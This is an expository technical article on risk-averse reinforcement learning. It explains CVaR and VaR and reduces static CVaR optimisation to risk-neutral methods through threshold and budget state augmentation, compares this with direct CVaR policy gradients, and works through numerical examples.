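# Risk-averse policy optimisation by reduction to risk-neutral methods

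## Tail risk, policy gradients and what a reduction would do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Standard algorithms maximise the average reward. The goal of risk-averse reinforcement learning is usually to make the worst outcomes less bad, and researchers have built many special-purpose algorithms for it. A reduction is meant to make these unnecessary by rewriting the learning problem so that an unmodified average-maximising algorithm finds the risk-averse solution.

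The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the program, or agent, observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment pays a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return G is the total reward of that episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards unless γ = 1. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. It can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, while a Markov policy depends only on the current state. The standard objective is the expected return E[G], and a single fixed rule from states to actions is enough to maximise it, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) recall in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*.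 An algorithm that maximises E[G] and ignores the rest of the return distribution is risk-neutral.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

A policy can be optimal in expectation and still unfit for use, because many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster in the average. Muni and colleagues give the examples of an autonomous car that shortens its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision, and a treatment plan that improves expected outcomes while a minority of patients end up sicker.

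Suppose ten episodes under some policy give these returns:

−40, −10, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 20

The mean is 4. A dull policy that earns exactly 3 every time therefore loses the comparison, if the mean is all that counts.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, define it as the smallest value z for which the probability of a return at or below z is at least α. With α = 0.2 and ten equally likely returns, that value is −10. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes, here the mean of −40 and −10, which is −25. The dull policy has a VaR and a CVaR of 3, so it now scores much higher on both measures.

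VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the returns within it are. If the worst return were −400 instead of −40, VaR would stay at −10 while CVaR would drop to −205. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) describes this advantage of CVaR as the ability to quantify dangers beyond VaR. CVaR is also coherent, meaning it satisfies a set of axioms for sensible risk measures. VaR violates one of these axioms and can fail to reward diversification. The parameter α sets the degree of caution. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean return, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst possible return.

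Gagne and Dayan define CVaR for continuous distributions as the mean of the values below VaR. In the finite list above, this would include only −40, the only return strictly below −10. Averaging over exactly the worst fraction α of returns solves this problem. If α cuts through a group of equal returns, only the share needed to make up that fraction counts.

Much of the literature comes from finance or control and works with costs to be minimised. The bad tail is then the upper one, and authors usually state a confidence level such as 0.8 where a reward paper would put α = 0.2. Converting between the two conventions means replacing the level by one minus itself and flipping the sign. The ten returns above, read as losses, have a CVaR of 25 at confidence level 0.8, which is the same as a CVaR of −25 at α = 0.2. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) lists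 mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for CVaR. It also supplied the formula on which reductions for CVaR build, which uses one extra number called the threshold.

### What ordinary policy gradients do

A policy-gradient algorithm represents the policy π by adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and nudges θ in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It runs the current policy for a whole episode, computes for each step t the return Gₜ that followed, and then updates

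θ ← θ + step size × Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ) points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. Multiplying it by Gₜ produces a large update toward actions that were followed by a high return, and a small update toward the others, or away from them if Gₜ is negative.

Policy gradient methods work even when the agent has no model of its environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the policy's factors contain θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the environment's terms. The gradient is then an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by acting and recording rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) singles this out as the beauty of the method.

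The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to learn a value baseline V(s), the expected return from state s, and use Gₜ − V(sₜ) in place of Gₜ. An action then becomes more likely only if its return was higher than expected. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, shows that the subtraction introduces no bias, because the action probabilities in any state sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The difference Gₜ − V(sₜ) estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

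A learned value function also helps with credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to an episode's result. If all the reward arrives at the end, without discounting, Gₜ is the same at every step, and REINFORCE gives decisive and irrelevant actions the same weight. When rewards arrive along the way, comparing rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) with V(sₜ) shows immediately whether a step went better or worse than expected. This matters later because one way of transforming a CVaR problem moves all the reward to the end of the episode.

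A policy gradient gives the direction of an update but not its size. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves that a new policy's expected return is at least a local estimate minus a penalty that grows with its distance from the old policy. An update that maximises this lower bound cannot reduce the expected return. Because the bound would permit only tiny steps, the practical algorithm, TRPO, maximises the local estimate under a cap on the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

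Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) achieves a similar effect with a simpler algorithm. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) clip the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, for instance to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that pushing a favourable change beyond that range doesn't increase the objective further. The algorithm can then make several passes over the same batch of episodes without ruining the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for a version with neither clipping nor a penalty.

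All of these techniques are designed to increase the expected return. TRPO's guarantee applies to E[G], and the value function V is also an expected return. Even if PPO worked perfectly, of the two policies above it would select the one that includes the −40, because that policy has the higher expected return.

### Risk measured once or at every step

There are two ways to apply a risk measure ρ, such as CVaR, to a problem with many steps. Static risk applies it once, to the return of the whole episode: ρ(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …). Nested risk applies it again at every step to what remains: ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …))). Terminology varies between papers. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses "iterated" for nested. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the field uses "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably,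 although a dynamic risk measure, strictly speaking, need not be nested.

Static and nested CVaR can differ even in a simple example. Let an episode have two steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and let α = 0.5. The return is 0 a quarter of the time, 10 half the time and 20 a quarter of the time. The worst half of episodes is all the zeros and half of the tens, so static CVaR is 5. Nested CVaR takes the worst half of outcomes at the second step, which is 0, and then at the first step, which is also 0, so it gives a total of 0, as if every draw were bad.

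Nested risk can differ between policies that have the same distribution of total reward. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two such policies. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, because static CVaR depends only on that distribution, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36.

Nested risk does have the advantage of convenience, since it has a step-by-step recursion and a Markov policy is always optimal for it. Wang and colleagues say the choice between the two objectives is up to the user, which seems fair. But a designer who wants the worst few per cent of episodes to go better is asking for static CVaR, which is the main subject from here on.

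### Why static CVaR has no recursion on the original state

The expected return obeys a Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The equation holds because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. The learner can therefore improve its decision in one state without knowing how it got there. CVaR has no such property, as an example from Gagne and Dayan shows.

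An agent that recomputes CVaR partway through an episode can abandon its own plan. Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent starts in state A, where its move ends the episode with a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, going right returns 0, while going left returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Viewed from A, the worst tenth of episodes are those that pass through B, so planning to go right there gives a CVaR of 0 and planning to go left gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The agent therefore plans to go left. But if it reaches B and recomputes CVaR with the same α, the worst tenth of outcomes has a return of −2 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes right.

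Both calculations are correct. Seen from A, reaching B accounts for the whole worst tenth of outcomes, so only the average within B matters. The agent cannot know this from B alone. Static CVaR is in this sense time-inconsistent, and the policy that maximises it is a precommitment, meaning that the agent fixes its plan at the start and sticks to it.

Rewards already received matter in the same way. Suppose an episode opens with a reward of 0 (probability 0.1) or 10 (probability 0.9), and both lead to the same state. There the agent chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 0 or 8 with equal probability. At α = 0.2, always taking the sure 2 gives a CVaR of 7, as does always gambling, but gambling only after the opening 0 gives 8. Every outcome after an opening 0 lies in the tail, so the gamble's higher mean raises the CVaR. Gambling after an opening 10 lowers it, because the tail then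 includes returns of 10 instead of 12. A Markov policy must act the same way after either opening because the state is the same, and randomising between the two actions does not raise its CVaR above 7.

This is an obstacle for standard PPO, whose value function takes the original state as input and learns by a recursion that static CVaR lacks. A policy that used the full history would avoid the problem, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the episode. The last example suggests a simpler remedy, since the agent only needed to remember one number, the reward so far.

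### Two routes to a risk-averse policy

One response is to derive a new algorithm for the tail objective itself. A direct CVaR gradient, for instance, is the derivative of CVaR with respect to θ, estimated from the worst fraction α of sampled episodes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) study this approach in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and report that methods focused on the worst returns often ignore strategies that produce high ones.

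The other response is to transform the problem, by enlarging the state and redefining the reward, and then solve it with an unchanged risk-neutral algorithm. Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, argue for this on practical grounds. An algorithm built for one risk measure often does not carry over to another, and a good risk-neutral algorithm is often hard to adapt for risk aversion. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already described a gap consistent with the second difficulty, noting that risk-neutral methods were using deep networks and distributed training while tabular and linear methods still dominated risk-averse experiments. A reduction would let risk-averse learning use those advances with little added complexity. According to Bisi and colleagues, it requires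 one or two extra state variables and one extra number to optimise.

The first question about a reduction is whether it is exact, meaning that an optimum of the transformed problem is also an optimum of the original. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this form for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They add a variable to the state that tracks the rewards so far. They then show that, for some starting value of that variable, the best risk-neutral policy in the enlarged problem attains the best possible risk value in the original. This policy is Markov in the enlarged problem but depends on history in the original, as the gambling example required.

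Exactness in this sense concerns only the optima. The theorem guarantees that a suitable starting value exists, but the user still has to find it. PPO may also end up with a policy well short of the optimum, particularly if the transformation has made rewards rare and credit assignment hard. An inexact shortcut can train smoothly towards the wrong policy.

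## 2000 to 2014: CVaR becomes an ordinary problem on a larger state

CVaR is awkward to optimise because it averages over the worst episodes only, and which episodes are the worst depends on the whole policy. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this while working on investment portfolios. They wrote CVaR as the solution of a small maximisation problem over one number, the threshold b. For returns, the formula is

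CVaR = max over b of { b − E[(b − G)⁺] / α }.

The notation (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which an episode's return G falls below the threshold b. Computing the expression inside the braces doesn't require ranking episodes, because each episode has its own shortfall and E takes the ordinary average.

### Why the best threshold is the value-at-risk

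The earlier example had ten returns, −40, −10, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 20, with α = 0.2. At b = −20, only the first return falls short, by 20, so the average shortfall is 2 and the expression equals −20 − 2/0.2 = −30. At b = −10, the average shortfall is 3 and the expression equals −25. At b = 8, three returns fall short, by 48, 18 and 2, and the expression equals 8 − 6.8/0.2 = −26. The largest of these values, −25, is the CVaR found earlier, and its threshold, b = −10, is the VaR.

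The general proof is short. Write C for the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes. For any b, the average shortfall is at least the part of it that comes from those worst episodes, and in each of them the shortfall is at least b − G. So E[(b − G)⁺] ≥ α(b − C), which rearranges to

b − E[(b − G)⁺] / α ≤ C.

So no threshold can give more than the CVaR. If b is the VaR, the worst fraction α of returns lies at or below b and all the others lie at or above it. Both inequalities then become equalities, so the expression equals C.

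The slope of the expression gives the same answer. Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount and the penalty by P(G < b)/α times that amount, so the expression keeps increasing until a fraction α of episodes falls below b. In the list above, every threshold from −10 to 6 is equally good, because no return lies between them. VaR is the lowest of these thresholds.

An investor can use the formula to optimise CVaR over the holdings and b together, and the same calculation gives VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that with many instruments this can often be done by linear programming. However, a portfolio involves a single decision, while an agent in an MDP makes a new one at every step.

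### Swapping the two maximisations

The designer wants the policy with the highest CVaR, and the formula expresses CVaR as a maximum over b. That makes two maximisations in a row, and their order does not matter:

max over π of CVaR(π) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over π of E[(b − G)⁺] }.

The minimum appears on the right because the shortfall enters with a minus sign. Swapping the order of the optimisations over b and over policies does not change the answer, because both are maximisations. If the formula had used a minimum over b, swapping that with the maximum over policies could have changed the answer.

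The task now has an inner problem, finding the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for a fixed threshold b, and an outer problem, finding the best b. The inner problem does not depend on α, so once it is solved for every b, the solutions can be used to find the best policy for any degree of caution.

The inner problem is to optimise an ordinary expectation, as risk-neutral algorithms do. These algorithms still cannot be applied directly, because the shortfall is not a sum of rewards. The positive part is taken after the rewards are added up, so (b − r₀ − r₁)⁺ does not split into one term for r₀ and another for r₁.

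### The augmented problem

Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) turned the inner problem into an ordinary MDP by adding one variable to the state. Average-value-at-risk is another name for CVaR. Their construction uses costs, but it is described below in terms of rewards.

1. Before the episode, choose a threshold b and set the budget b₀ equal to it.
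2. At step t, let the policy see the pair (sₜ, bₜ) and choose an action.
3. When the environment pays rₜ and moves to the next state, update the budget to bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − rₜ)/γ.
4. Pay the learning algorithm nothing during the episode. After the last of T steps, pay it −(b_T)⁺, which is minus whatever the rewards have failed to cover.

Without discounting, the budget is the threshold minus the rewards so far. The division by γ keeps the budget in the units of the current step. For example, suppose γ = 0.5, b = 4, and the two rewards are 1 and 2. The return is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the shortfall is 2. The budget goes from 4 to (4 − 1)/0.5 = 6 and then to (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8. The final payment of −8 arrives after two steps, so its discounted value is 0.5² × (−8) = −2. In general, the discounted final payment equals minus the shortfall of the original return, so an algorithm that maximises the expected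 discounted reward in the augmented problem minimises the expected shortfall.

The budget is easy to simulate because its update is a known formula and the agent has nothing new to learn about the environment. The drawbacks are a continuous extra state variable and a reward that arrives only at the end.

### Why a Markov policy on the larger state is enough

We still need to show that an agent using only the current state and budget can do as well as one that also uses other details of the past, such as the order in which the rewards came.

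Define a function W by working backwards from the end. With no steps left, W_T(s, b) = (b)⁺. For earlier steps,

Wₜ(s, b) = min over a of γ E[Wₜ₊₁(s′, (b − r)/γ)].

The claim is that no policy, whatever use it makes of the past, can have an expected shortfall below Wₜ(s, b) after a history that ends in state s with budget b. At the end of the episode this holds by definition. Suppose it holds from step t + 1 onwards, and write the return from step t as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Then

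(b − Gₜ)⁺ = γ((b − rₜ)/γ − Gₜ₊₁)⁺.

The brackets on the right contain the new budget minus the return still to come. By the assumption about step t + 1, the expected value of the right-hand side is at least γE[Wₜ₊₁(s′, (b − r)/γ)], whatever action a the policy takes. This is at least Wₜ(s, b), because Wₜ(s, b) is the minimum of that quantity over actions. Randomising between actions averages these values, so the result cannot be below the smallest of them. The claim therefore holds at step t and, by repeating the argument, at every step.

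A policy reaches this lower bound if it always takes an action that attains the minimum in the definition of W. That action depends only on s, b and the number of steps left, because the probabilities of the next reward and state depend only on s and a. (The step count can be part of the state.) Bäuerle and Ott reach the same conclusion by matching the shortfall to the value function of the augmented MDP and applying a standard theorem. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) give a direct proof for episodes of fixed length in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*.

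For CVaR, let b* be the best threshold in the outer problem and π* the best policy for it. The CVaR of π* is the maximum of the expression over all thresholds, so it is at least the expression's value at b*. That value is the highest CVaR any policy can reach, so π* is optimal for the original objective.

These arguments assume that the minima and maxima exist. The inner minimum always exists with finitely many actions, and Bäuerle and Ott give compactness and continuity conditions for continuous action sets. The outer maximum exists if rewards are bounded. A very low threshold produces no shortfall, so the expression equals b, while at a very high threshold the penalty grows faster than b (for α below 1). The best threshold therefore lies between the lowest and highest possible returns. Bäuerle and Ott also cover infinite episodes with γ < 1. Rewards after step n can then change the shortfall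 by at most a multiple of γⁿ, so the finite-horizon solutions converge, and a single fixed rule on states and budgets is optimal. Uğurlu (2015), in *Controlled Markov Decision Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, shows that optimal policies also exist for unbounded costs, with a threshold chosen heuristically in advance.

### What the budget does to time-inconsistency

The budget also stops the agent from abandoning its plan. In Gagne and Dayan's example, recomputing CVaR at B made the agent go right instead of left. With a budget, the agent starts with b = 1, the VaR under the original plan, and still has a budget of 1 when it reaches B. Going left from there leaves an expected shortfall of 0.3 and going right leaves a shortfall of 1, so the agent goes left, as planned.

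Bäuerle and Ott conclude more generally that a decision maker who expresses caution by fixing b instead of α has a time-consistent objective, in which the threshold adapts to the rewards received, and can skip the outer problem. However, a threshold is harder to interpret in advance than "the worst 5 per cent", because the α it corresponds to depends on the best policy.

In their numerical example, a gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. The gambler may stake any whole amount up to the current capital. They computed the best policy for each of twelve levels of caution and simulated each one 100,000 times. The table gives the estimated CVaR of the final capital for four of these policies, with the levels converted to α and rounded.

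| Policy optimised for | CVaR at α = 0.88 | at α = 0.51 | at α = 0.25 | at α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.88 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.51 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.25 | 9.23 | 8.68 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.025 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each policy does best at the level it was built for. The boldest policy bets everything every time and ends with 0 or 160, while the most cautious never bets. Using a policy that is too bold does more harm than using one that is too cautious. A gambler who wants protection at α = 0.25 but uses the policy for 0.51 loses nearly all of the benefit, whereas erring towards caution still leaves 5.

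### Utility functions

An episode's total can be scored at the end by functions other than minus the positive part of the budget. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) allows any continuous, strictly increasing utility function U. Its objective is the certainty equivalent U⁻¹(E[U(G)]), the sure return that a decision maker with utility U values as much as the uncertain return G. A policy that maximises E[U(G)] also maximises the certainty equivalent, so there is no outer problem. The risk-neutral problem adds y, the original reward collected so far, to the state, and its only reward is U(y) at the end. Bäuerle and Rieder trace the idea of summarising the past in this way to work by Kreps in 1977.

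With discounting, the general case needs two extra state variables, because the next reward adds γᵗr to the total and the agent has to know the discount weight γᵗ as well as y. CVaR needs only one because (γx)⁺ = γ(x)⁺, which lets the agent divide the budget by γ at each step instead of tracking the discount weight. Power and logarithmic utilities scale similarly, so they also need only one variable, the ratio of y to the discount weight.

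Exponential utility is simpler still. Since e^(y+x) = eʸ × eˣ, the rewards already received multiply the value of every continuation by the same factor and cannot affect which action is best. Without discounting, a Markov policy on the original state is therefore optimal. (The entropic risk measure is built on this utility. A later overview by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, treats it together with CVaR.)

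Some problems need no extra state variable. In the casino game, the current capital already reflects all past gains, so the original state is enough under any of these objectives once the starting threshold is fixed. Under logarithmic utility, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the capital, where p > 0.5 is the probability of winning. At p = 0.8, this is 60 per cent in every game, regardless of how much capital the gambler has or how many games remain.

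### A two-stage example

Most environments do not record past rewards so conveniently. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues contains an example small enough to solve by hand. In state s₁, every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to s₂. In s₂, the agent chooses between a₁, which gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and a₂, which always gives 0.5. The episode then ends. Rewards are not discounted, and α = 0.25.

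| Choice in s₂ | Distribution of the return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| always a₁ | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| always a₂ | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| a₁ after a reward of 0, a₂ after a reward of 1 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

As in the earlier gambling example, the best policy gambles only after a first reward of 0. In the worst quarter of its episodes, half return 0 and half return 1.5, so its CVaR is 0.75. Randomising also does not help a Markov policy here. If it takes a₁ with probability q, the CVaR falls from 0.5 at q = 0 to 1/3 at q = 2/3, then rises back to 0.5 at q = 1.

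To solve the problem by the reduction, start in s₂ with some budget b′. For b′ between 0.5 and 1.5, a₁ leaves an expected shortfall of 0.25b′ and a₂ leaves b′ − 0.5. These are equal at b′ = 2/3. Working out the remaining ranges in the same way gives a complete rule for s₂:

- With a budget of 0 or less, the choice doesn't matter, because neither action leaves a shortfall.
- Between 0 and 2/3, a₂ is better.
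- Above 2/3, a₁ is better.

If the agent starts with threshold b, its budget in s₂ is b after a reward of 0 and b − 1 after a reward of 1. Averaging the two shortfalls solves the inner problem for that b, and subtracting four times the average from b gives the outer objective.

| Threshold b | Action after 0 | Action after 1 | Smallest expected shortfall | Outer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a₂ | either | 0 | 0.5 |
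| 2/3 | either | either | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 1 | a₁ | either | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | a₁ | a₂ | 3/16 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | a₁ | a₁ | 7/8 | −1 |

The maximum is at b = 1.5, where the reactive policy gives a CVaR of 0.75, as expected. The same shortfalls can be used to solve the problem for other values of α. For example, at α = 0.5 the best threshold is again 1.5, where the outer objective is 1.5 − 2 × 3/16 = 1.125.

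At a suboptimal threshold, the outer objective can be well below the CVaR of the policy paired with that threshold. At b = 2.5, the objective is −1, but the policy in that row always takes a₁ and has a CVaR of 0.5. The gap arises only because 2.5 is a bad threshold for evaluating that policy.

The outer objective has two peaks, 0.5 at b = 0.5 and 0.75 at b = 1.5, and drops to 1/3 between them at b = 2/3. For any single policy, the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is concave in b, so it cannot have two peaks. But the outer objective takes the best policy's value at each b, and the maximum of several concave curves need not be concave. Here the curve for "always a₂" peaks at b = 0.5 and the curve for the reactive policy peaks at b = 1.5.

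This can trap a naive search. Moving b uphill in small steps from 0.4 stops at 0.5. Alternating between the two levels does no better from some starting points. If it starts with "always a₂", whose VaR is 0.5, it sets b to 0.5. The best policy for that b has no shortfall and again has a VaR of 0.5, so the procedure converges to a CVaR of 0.5.

Learning the inner policy can also stall before it reaches the optimum. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on this example with REINFORCE and two versions of PPO, using a method that compares all the possible starting budgets. Although the problem has only one real decision, all three algorithms levelled off at a Markov policy after about 2,000 steps and needed about 8,000 to reach the optimum of 0.75. Wang and colleagues suggest that Markov policies are local optima that are easier to learn.

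### Why a new reward on the original state will not do

The two-stage example shows that changing the reward without enlarging the state is not enough. Suppose an agent maximises the expected sum of new rewards for s₁ and s₂, which may depend on the state, the action and even the payment just received. What happened in s₁ does not affect what the agent can still earn in s₂. The reactive policy takes a₁ in some episodes and a₂ in others, so it can be optimal only if both actions have the same expected new reward. But then every policy for s₂ is optimal, including the two that score 0.5, so maximising the new reward does not favour the reactive policy.

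Other risk-sensitive tasks have the same difficulty. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward on the original state to express a risk-sensitive task, and find that most such tasks do not meet them. The augmented problem avoids this limitation because its reward is Markov on the larger state, where the budget distinguishes the two histories.

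### Conditions for exactness

The reduction gives the policy with the highest static CVaR if four conditions hold. Each can fail in practice, and the resulting loss is sometimes easy to calculate.

- The return must be a sum of rewards, discounted or not, and the agent must observe each reward as it arrives. Otherwise it cannot keep the budget up to date.
- The policy must take the budget as an input. Adopting the final payment without showing the agent its budget is not enough. In the two-stage example with b = 1.5, the best policy that sees only s₂ always takes a₁, and its CVaR is 0.5.
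- The algorithm must solve the inner problem. If its policy at the best threshold has an expected shortfall that is ε too high, the CVaR can fall short of the optimum by as much as ε/α. At α = 0.05 the error grows by a factor of 20.
- The search over b must be global. Bäuerle and Ott warn that each evaluation of the outer objective means solving an entire MDP and that the objective is in general not convex (in rewards, not concave). They propose "a suitable bisection procedure", but ordinary bisection can settle on the wrong peak.

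A grid of thresholds is safer. The smallest expected shortfall never decreases as b rises, so rounding the best threshold down by δ lowers CVaR by at most δ, for any α. A grid with spacing 0.01 therefore comes within 0.01 of the optimum if the inner solutions are exact. In some problems a local search is enough. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (Miller and Yang, 2017) uses the same two levels for systems that evolve continuously, and gives conditions under which the outer objective is convex and differentiable in its cost convention. The second peak in the two-stage example shows that even an MDP with only two states can lack this shape.

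## 2014 to 2024: gradients computed from the worst episodes

Bäuerle and Ott's method works backwards through a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed how to improve CVaR using only sampled episodes, by differentiating CVaR directly instead of reformulating the problem. Policy gradients of this kind were still the most popular approach to CVaR in reinforcement learning in 2022, according to Greenberg and colleagues, who also showed that these methods can fail badly.

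### Deriving the direct gradient

Suppose the return has a continuous distribution with density f(z), which depends on the policy's parameters θ, and let q be its VaR. Then

∫ f(z) dz = α and CVaR = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz,

where both integrals run from the lowest possible return up to q. Changing θ changes the density and also moves q, the edge of the tail. Differentiating both equations gives

0 = ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q)∇q

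∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q)∇q ].

By the first of these, f(q)∇q equals −∫ ∇f(z) dz. Substituting this into the second removes ∇q, which would be hard to estimate:

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz.

Writing ∇f as f∇log f turns the integral into an average over the worst fraction α of returns. The density of the return is rarely known, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the formula also holds with the probability of a whole episode in its place. As in REINFORCE, only the policy's factors in that probability contain θ, so

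∇CVaR = E[ (G − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), given that G ≤ q ].

The algorithm estimates this as follows.

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort their returns and take the one in position αN from the bottom (rounded up) as the estimate q̂.
3. Give each episode with a return Gᵢ at or below q̂ the weight (Gᵢ − q̂)/(αN), and every other episode the weight 0.
4. Multiply each episode's weight by its sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), add up the results and move θ in that direction.

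No weight is positive, so the algorithm makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, and other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. For the ten returns used earlier and α = 0.5, q̂ is 9 and the five lowest returns get weights of −9.8, −3.8, −0.6, −0.2 and 0. At α = 0.2, the return of −40 gets a weight of −15 and the return of −10 gets 0, so one episode determines the whole update.

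### The baseline and the bias

An ordinary policy gradient stays correct whatever constant one subtracts from the return. When the gradient is computed from only the worst episodes, the constant must be q, because subtracting q accounts for the movement of the tail's edge as the policy changes. Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with a return that is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Applying the ordinary formula to the worst half of the samples, without subtracting q, gives 1 − 0.8θ on average. (Their appendix has a plus sign here, but the error is equally large.) At θ = 10 the result is about −7, and following it would lower returns. The sign is wrong because the returns in the tail are still positive, so the ordinary formula makes them more likely.

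Estimating q from the same batch of episodes introduces a bias. Tamar and colleagues show that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so quadrupling the batch size N halves the bound. They also prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum of CVaR if the step sizes shrink and the batches slowly grow. For example, if the step size at update i is 1/i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is large enough, which is about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update.

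These results assume that the return has a continuous distribution. For discrete rewards, Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to the total reward, and they call the issue unimportant in practice. They had no trouble with it in their Tetris test, although both the risk-averse and risk-neutral controllers started from a partly trained policy.

In the Tetris experiment, clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting to clear several lines together could earn more points but was riskier. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the risk-averse controller traded some average score for a higher CVaR. It tended to avoid deep wells, which can earn many points when a piece fills them but make the stack higher. With α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, only the two worst games contribute to each gradient estimate. In that setting, importance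 sampling, which draws bad games more often and corrects their weights, more than doubled the speed of convergence. It requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the designer can change.

### REINFORCE on the augmented problem gives the same weights

In the augmented problem, the only reward comes at the end of the episode and is −(b − G)⁺, the negative of the shortfall. REINFORCE therefore multiplies each episode's sum of ∇ log π by −(b − Gᵢ)⁺ and averages over the N episodes. If b = q̂, this reward is Gᵢ − q̂ when Gᵢ ≤ q̂ and 0 otherwise. Dividing it by α, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, gives the same weights as the direct gradient.

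Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is at its maximum when b is the VaR. Its slope in b is zero there, so a small shift in the best threshold has no first-order effect on CVaR, and b can be held at the VaR while differentiating only with respect to θ. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, also note that differentiating the formula leads to a similar update. Bisi and colleagues set the threshold to the VaR of each new batch before passing the transformed episodes to a risk-neutral algorithm. If that algorithm is plain REINFORCE, the weights are again those of the direct gradient.

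The bias comes from using the same episodes to set the threshold and compute the update. If the threshold is fixed before the batch is sampled, REINFORCE gives an unbiased gradient of the expected shortfall.

One of the two remaining differences between the routes is the policy's input. In the augmented problem, the input includes the budget, whereas the direct gradient is normally used with a policy π(a | s) that depends only on the original state. The gradient formula would also allow a policy that uses the history, but Tamar and colleagues used a Markov policy for Tetris while acknowledging that it might not be optimal. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes combining a direct gradient with a Markov policy as common.

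The other difference is that any risk-neutral method, such as PPO, can replace REINFORCE in the augmented problem. There, a value function V(s, b) helps to judge individual actions, whereas the direct gradient gives every action in an episode the same weight.

### CVaR as a constraint

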